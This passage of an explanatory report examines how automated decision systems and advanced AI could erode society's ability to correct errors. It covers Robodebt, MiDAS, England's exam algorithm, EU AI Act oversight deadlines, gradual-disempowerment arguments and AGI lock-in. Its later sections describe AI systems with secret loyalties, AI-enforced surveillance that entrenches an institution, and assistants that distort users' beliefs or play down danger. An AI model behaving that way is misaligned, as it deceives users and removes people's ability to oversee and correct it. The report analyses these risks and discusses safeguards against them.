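An independent appeal gives people back a way to challenge the system's decisions. The appeal body must be free to reject the system's interpretation, and it should not use the same model to prepare its decisions. The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals met both conditions and still failed to correct the rule, because hundreds of its rulings stayed unpublished and the department applied them only to the people who had appealed. A useful appeal system therefore also needs published rulings and a duty to look for everyone else affected by the same mistake. Since most people never appeal, the agency should also send the appeal body a random sample of refusals. These measures require skilled staff and will use up some of the savings from automation.

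Keeping human staff preserves local knowledge and a way to make decisions without the AI. An agency with 200,000 claims a year would need about 12 full-time staff to decide 5 percent of them without AI, at two hours each. The agency could then continuously compare their decisions with the system's. But those 12 people would need 20 years to decide a full year's claims, so a staff large enough to detect a failure may be far too small to take over during one.

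Human involvement does not guarantee good decisions either. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. The state later found that 85 percent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44 percent of those in which a person had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates is not an exact measure of the effect of human involvement.

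People who can switch a system off regain the ability to respond to its errors. After England cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, an algorithm adjusted teachers' estimated grades to match each school's past results. It lowered about 39 percent of A-level grades, which universities use for admissions. Students protested, and in August the government abandoned the adjustments four days after releasing the results.

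Unlike Robodebt's victims, the English students could easily see what had happened to them, because they all got their results on the same day and soon learned what grades their teachers had recommended. The government could also replace the results with those recommendations, which it already had. But the recommendations were flawed too, since the share of grades at A or above rose from 25 percent the year before to 38 percent.

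An off switch is therefore useful only if the agency has decided in advance what will replace the system. Switching off one kind of decision may be enough. As with the circuit breaker suggested earlier, a benefit agency could suspend automated refusals while continuing to approve claims, though it would make some wrong payments.

### What EU law requires

European Union law already gives people some rights to challenge automated decisions, but its most detailed rules on human oversight do not apply yet. The AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" uses, including deciding benefit claims, scoring borrowers and screening job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of these rules in July 2026. The table shows the position in December 2026.

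| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Limits on fully automated decisions (data protection law) | 25 May 2018 |
| Explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI (AI Act) | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Human review of automated credit assessments (consumer credit law) | 20 November 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk uses such as benefits, credit and hiring (AI Act) | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products (AI Act) | 2 August 2028 |
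| Full compliance for older high-risk systems used by public authorities (AI Act) | 2 August 2030 |

Article 14 of the AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, reject or reverse their results, and stop them. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Australia's aged-care assessors, who lost the power to change a result, would not meet that standard. But the earlier experiments with caseworkers and doctors suggest that a reviewer with full authority may still approve many wrong answers.

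High-risk systems in use before the new rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A ministry that introduces a benefit system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the oversight rules apply.

It is unclear whether a refused claimant can rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86 before December 2027. The amendment did not change the right's start date, but it postponed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk.

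For now, the main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that have serious effects and involve no human. When a company makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. When a law authorizes a public agency to automate decisions, that law must provide suitable safeguards, so a benefit claimant's rights depend partly on their country's rules. An organization can't avoid Article 22 just by buying a score from someone else, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

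The GDPR may change. EU member states agreed in October 2026 on their position for negotiating amendments to it, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

Borrowers have recently gained a more specific right to ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), but each country does so through its own legislation.

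Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment delaying the Act only bought time. Officially, the Act was delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026, standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published just one of the standards that developers need, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Developers will also have to monitor high-risk systems after selling them, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists European Commission guidance on how to do this for September 2027.

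These duties mostly concern one system or one person's case at a time, and none requires banks or agencies to check whether their systems wrongly refuse the same people. But individual reviews can supply some of the missing evidence. If a seasonal worker asks a bank employee to reconsider her rejection, gets the loan and repays it, the bank will have its first record that contradicts the model.

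## Could lost error correction become impossible to restore?

A society can usually fix a bad decision because its courts, elections, critics and rival suppliers still work. If the decision damages those channels, people may not notice the damage or be able to undo it. When a ministry applies a wrong rule to disability claims, appeals may eventually expose the mistake. But if the ministry abolishes appeals because it believes its AI system rarely errs, it loses the evidence that could prove it wrong. Popper's method of making one change and watching the effects would not help, because the ministry would need the appeals to see the effects.

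Such a loss need not be permanent, since the next government could bring appeals back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose meaningful influence over important decisions and that they permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. Robodebt and the studies of shared AI errors are relevant to the first condition. The second is much harder to test, because nobody can observe whether a loss will last forever.

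### When institutions no longer need people

The best-known argument that the loss could be permanent comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think it could happen without any AI system trying to seize power, and even if each system does what its owner asks. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees this.
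2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Failure in one system spreads to the others.
6. People eventually become unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

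In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. If AI does most of the work, people lose their wages and therefore much of their power as customers.

Governments also depend on workers for revenue. Suppose taxes on wages supply €60 of every €100 a government collects. A policy that drives away a tenth of the workforce then costs it €6. If AI companies pay most of the tax and wages supply only €5, the same policy costs 50 cents. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens. Governments also need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders that an automated force might carry out.

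The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined everyone who adopted it tended to die out. AI systems that write and pass on ideas among themselves would remove that limit.

These pressures reinforce one another. Companies that keep people in charge may lose business to companies that don't, and the winners can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising. Fixing one system may weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them. The economy might grow quickly while this happens, so few people would see a reason to object.

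### Would people stop it?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages could disappear but points out that people would still own the capital. AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned. Because few people own much capital, Davidson expects power to become concentrated among a few. He doubts that everyone would lose power unless AI is misaligned (pursues goals people did not intend), because the heads of governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to coordinate.

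David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered the point about ownership in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings once held absolute power and later became figureheads. But Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small share of a much larger economy. The example of kings is also imperfect, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious at the time.

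Even Davidson's milder outcome would damage error correction. A few thousand owners and officials might quickly fix mistakes that hurt them, but they would have little reason to fix those that hurt everyone else, and nobody could vote them out.

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit answers people who expect the state to redistribute wealth. He says that when he explains why states might stop caring about citizens, these people appeal to democratic culture, and when he explains how culture might drift, they go back to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture would all be becoming less dependent on people at the same time. The protections could therefore fail together, though this argument does not show that they will.

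Davidson also thinks that people could deal with the problem as it emerges, with AI's help. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit replies that powerful companies and governments, already changed by weaker AI, will build the most capable AI, so it will probably serve them rather than each citizen. A slow decline gives people more time, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control might go undetected until people have given up their authority.

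People may also prefer advisers who do not warn them. To strengthen the argument, Davidson imagines customers choosing AI that plays down the danger, and companies competing to supply it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence for this. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. The study looked at individual chats, so we can infer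 little from it about whether institutions are losing the ability to correct themselves.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People organize when a technology threatens them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička thinks serious conflict is more likely than a smooth decline. Such resistance makes a quiet decline less plausible, but it does not always succeed. The textile workers, for example, did not stop the machines. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that governments could use AI to predict and suppress protests.

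### How AI could make institutions last

Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse, even if most people come to see it as a mistake. In the past, even brutal governments eventually changed because rulers died, soldiers rebelled, neighbours invaded or new technologies spread new values. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all these sources of change. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

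An institution would first have to preserve its goals. It could store them in great detail, even as an AI system that can answer questions about situations its founders never imagined. To protect them from damage, it could keep several copies and follow the majority. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage, three copies reduce the chance of failure to about 3 in a million, and five reduce it to about 1 in 100 million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them in different places.

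The institution would then need staff who stayed loyal. Human officials have their own ambitions, but developers could test AI officials in thousands of simulated situations. If an AI official's goals might have drifted, the institution could start an unchanged copy of the original and ask what it would do. A very cautious institution could stop research in philosophy or technology that might lead its AI systems to change their values.

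Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If it already dominated the world's economy and armies, it could watch everyone closely enough to stop rivals from building weapons or establishing a competing power.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but they make few claims about how likely this is. Their argument assumes that someone learns to give AI reliable goals, which they consider its least certain part. It also assumes that most major powers agree to create the institution or that it becomes dominant some other way. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age, so removing one source of change may do little to prolong a regime while others remain.

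The methods that protect a good goal would protect a mistaken one equally well. A majority vote among copies removes random changes, but if the founders made a mistake, every copy contains it and the vote would not remove it.

### Locking in a value, a ruler or a method

What people could still correct depends on what the institution locks in. The table's examples come from Finnveden and colleagues' list of goals an AI system could preserve.

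| What is locked in | Example | What people could still correct |
|---|---|---|
| A value | Always honour a particular religion | How to pursue the value, but not the value itself |
| A ruler | Always do what one group would have wanted | Only what the group would agree to change |
| A method of deciding | Always make decisions democratically | Most decisions, but not the method |

A locked-in value cannot change even if everyone, including whoever established it, comes to regret it. A locked-in ruler may still change his mind, but he can also forbid anyone to tell him he is wrong. *Here Are The Pathways* describes several ways AI could help someone take and keep that kind of power, including better surveillance and AI systems with secret loyalties. One proposed safeguard is to audit AI systems for hidden instructions to favour a person or group.

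Locking in a method for making decisions can protect error correction. For example, a constitution that guarantees elections makes them hard to abolish, so that people can keep changing everything else. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every change except those that come about through processes people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

A society could also lock in a bad method without choosing to. Suppose officials use one AI model to decide claims, judges use it to hear appeals, and ministers use it to judge whether the system works. Anyone who doubts an answer ends up asking the same model again. People would have no independent way to find out that the model was wrong, even though nobody had seized power or locked in particular values. Ordinary AI centralization seems most likely to produce this kind of lock-in, though no country has come close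 to it.

### When separate decisions do permanent harm

Too little central coordination can also cause irreversible harm. A shared check is safer than separate ones when a single error anywhere would be a disaster, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 laboratories, where one could release an engineered disease that nobody can contain. Society can't rely on trial and error if the first error kills most of the people who would have learned from it.

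Gradual disempowerment is partly a coordination problem too. Every company might prefer to keep people in charge but fear losing to rivals that don't. Kulveit and colleagues note that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he knows of no good solution and thinks the options are even worse for people who reject every collective way of steering the future. Finnveden and colleagues also count permanent disunity as a possible lock-in, because independent groups that spread into space in different directions might never again be able to agree on anything.

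Countries can agree on a limit without having one authority decide everything. For example, they can jointly ban a dangerous experiment and still run their own courts, schools and benefit offices in different ways. But the ban needs inspectors, and the people who enforce it could abuse their power.

### What makes a loss hard to undo

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how a temporary loss of error correction could become permanent. Institutions come to see human judgement as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People then lose the ability to do the work, and eventually they can't challenge the system. This sequence is a conjecture, but several parts of it have happened on a smaller scale.

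Skills and records can disappear together. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the country's nuclear weapons agency had struggled to make Fogbank, a secret warhead material it had produced in the 1980s. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. It recovered the ability, but the problem cost $69 million and delayed its programme by at least a year. The loss was reversible for a rich government that knew exactly what it was missing.

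The evidence that AI reduces people's skills is mixed, and some skills are safe to lose. Sharma and colleagues point out that sailors who have satellite navigation are not worse off because they can no longer navigate by the stars. But a benefit agency still needs some people who can decide a claim without AI, and the people who would have trained their replacements may be the first to leave.

Alternatives are much easier to restore if someone has kept them. American seed companies recovered from the 1970 corn blight because they still had fertile lines, and England could abandon its exam algorithm because it had the teachers' grades. An agency could keep its old decision guides, a sample of past case files and a working paper process. There is little evidence on how often agencies discard them when they adopt AI.

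Dependence on a supplier can outlast a public scandal. Faulty accounts from Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office, contributed to the convictions of more than 900 people who ran local branches. The High Court ruled in 2019 that Horizon had defects, but the Post Office was still using it in 2025 because replacing it was so difficult. Horizon was not AI, but an AI system that handled every benefit claim could be at least as hard to remove. A supplier can also leave before its customers are ready, as the suspension of access to advanced models in June 2026 showed.

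People who benefit from a system may also defend it after others see that it has failed. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which spent decades influencing governments and public opinion. Jedlička imagines AI companies, their workers and dependent firms forming a political bloc. Lobbying by AI companies is already common, but the idea that it could make a bad system permanent is still speculative.

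### What could reopen the choice

Rivalry between countries and between companies gives people alternatives to compare and switch to. Jedlička expects AI to develop differently in the United States, China and the European Union because their laws and institutions differ, which makes one permanent worldwide outcome less likely. If one country's automated courts fail, people elsewhere can see it and may avoid the same mistake. Laboratories also compete for customers, and the payment data from late 2026 show customers moving between suppliers. But rivalry also makes it harder to slow down, because any country or company that pauses may fall behind.

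Open-weight models also keep an alternative available, but a government that switched to its own copy would still need computers, skilled staff and a way to move its records, and the copy may become outdated.

An agency that replaces its model every year has regular chances to reconsider, and an error in one model may last only a year. But the instructions, data and office procedures may stay the same, and then a wrong rule in the instructions will remain after every upgrade. Jedlička adds that early choices about training data and safety rules can carry over into later models. Replacing a model also does little to restore human judgement if the agency never considers working without one.

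Coordination can sometimes undo a lock-in that nobody could escape alone. Before the American Civil War, US railways used more than twenty incompatible track widths, and a railway that switched alone would no longer have connected with its neighbours. In 1886 most railways in the South changed together, moving one rail on about 11,500 miles of track in about two days. They could do this because they agreed on the problem and still had workers who could fix it.

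None of this evidence shows a modern society permanently losing its ability to correct errors. Lost skills, dependence on suppliers and powerful defenders have prolonged some mistakes, while competition and replacement have ended others. It is a conjecture that the factors that prolong mistakes could combine to make the loss permanent, and also a conjecture that competition will always prevent this.

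### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems. His main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction. In a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham reads from a letter by the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The institute reported that companies were already using AI to build their next models but called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go.

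The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

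Britain hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The AI Security Institute will first publish details of proposed international standards and is offering to evaluate companies' models. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The announcement names no other country that has agreed to the plan and specifies no penalty for breaking it.

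The first three guardrails would help people notice errors, report them and respond, but they mainly concern the developers of advanced AI. They do not require a ministry to keep the staff, records or second supplier it would need after intervening. A government could test whether it has these by switching off one of its own systems for a week and trying to do the work another way.
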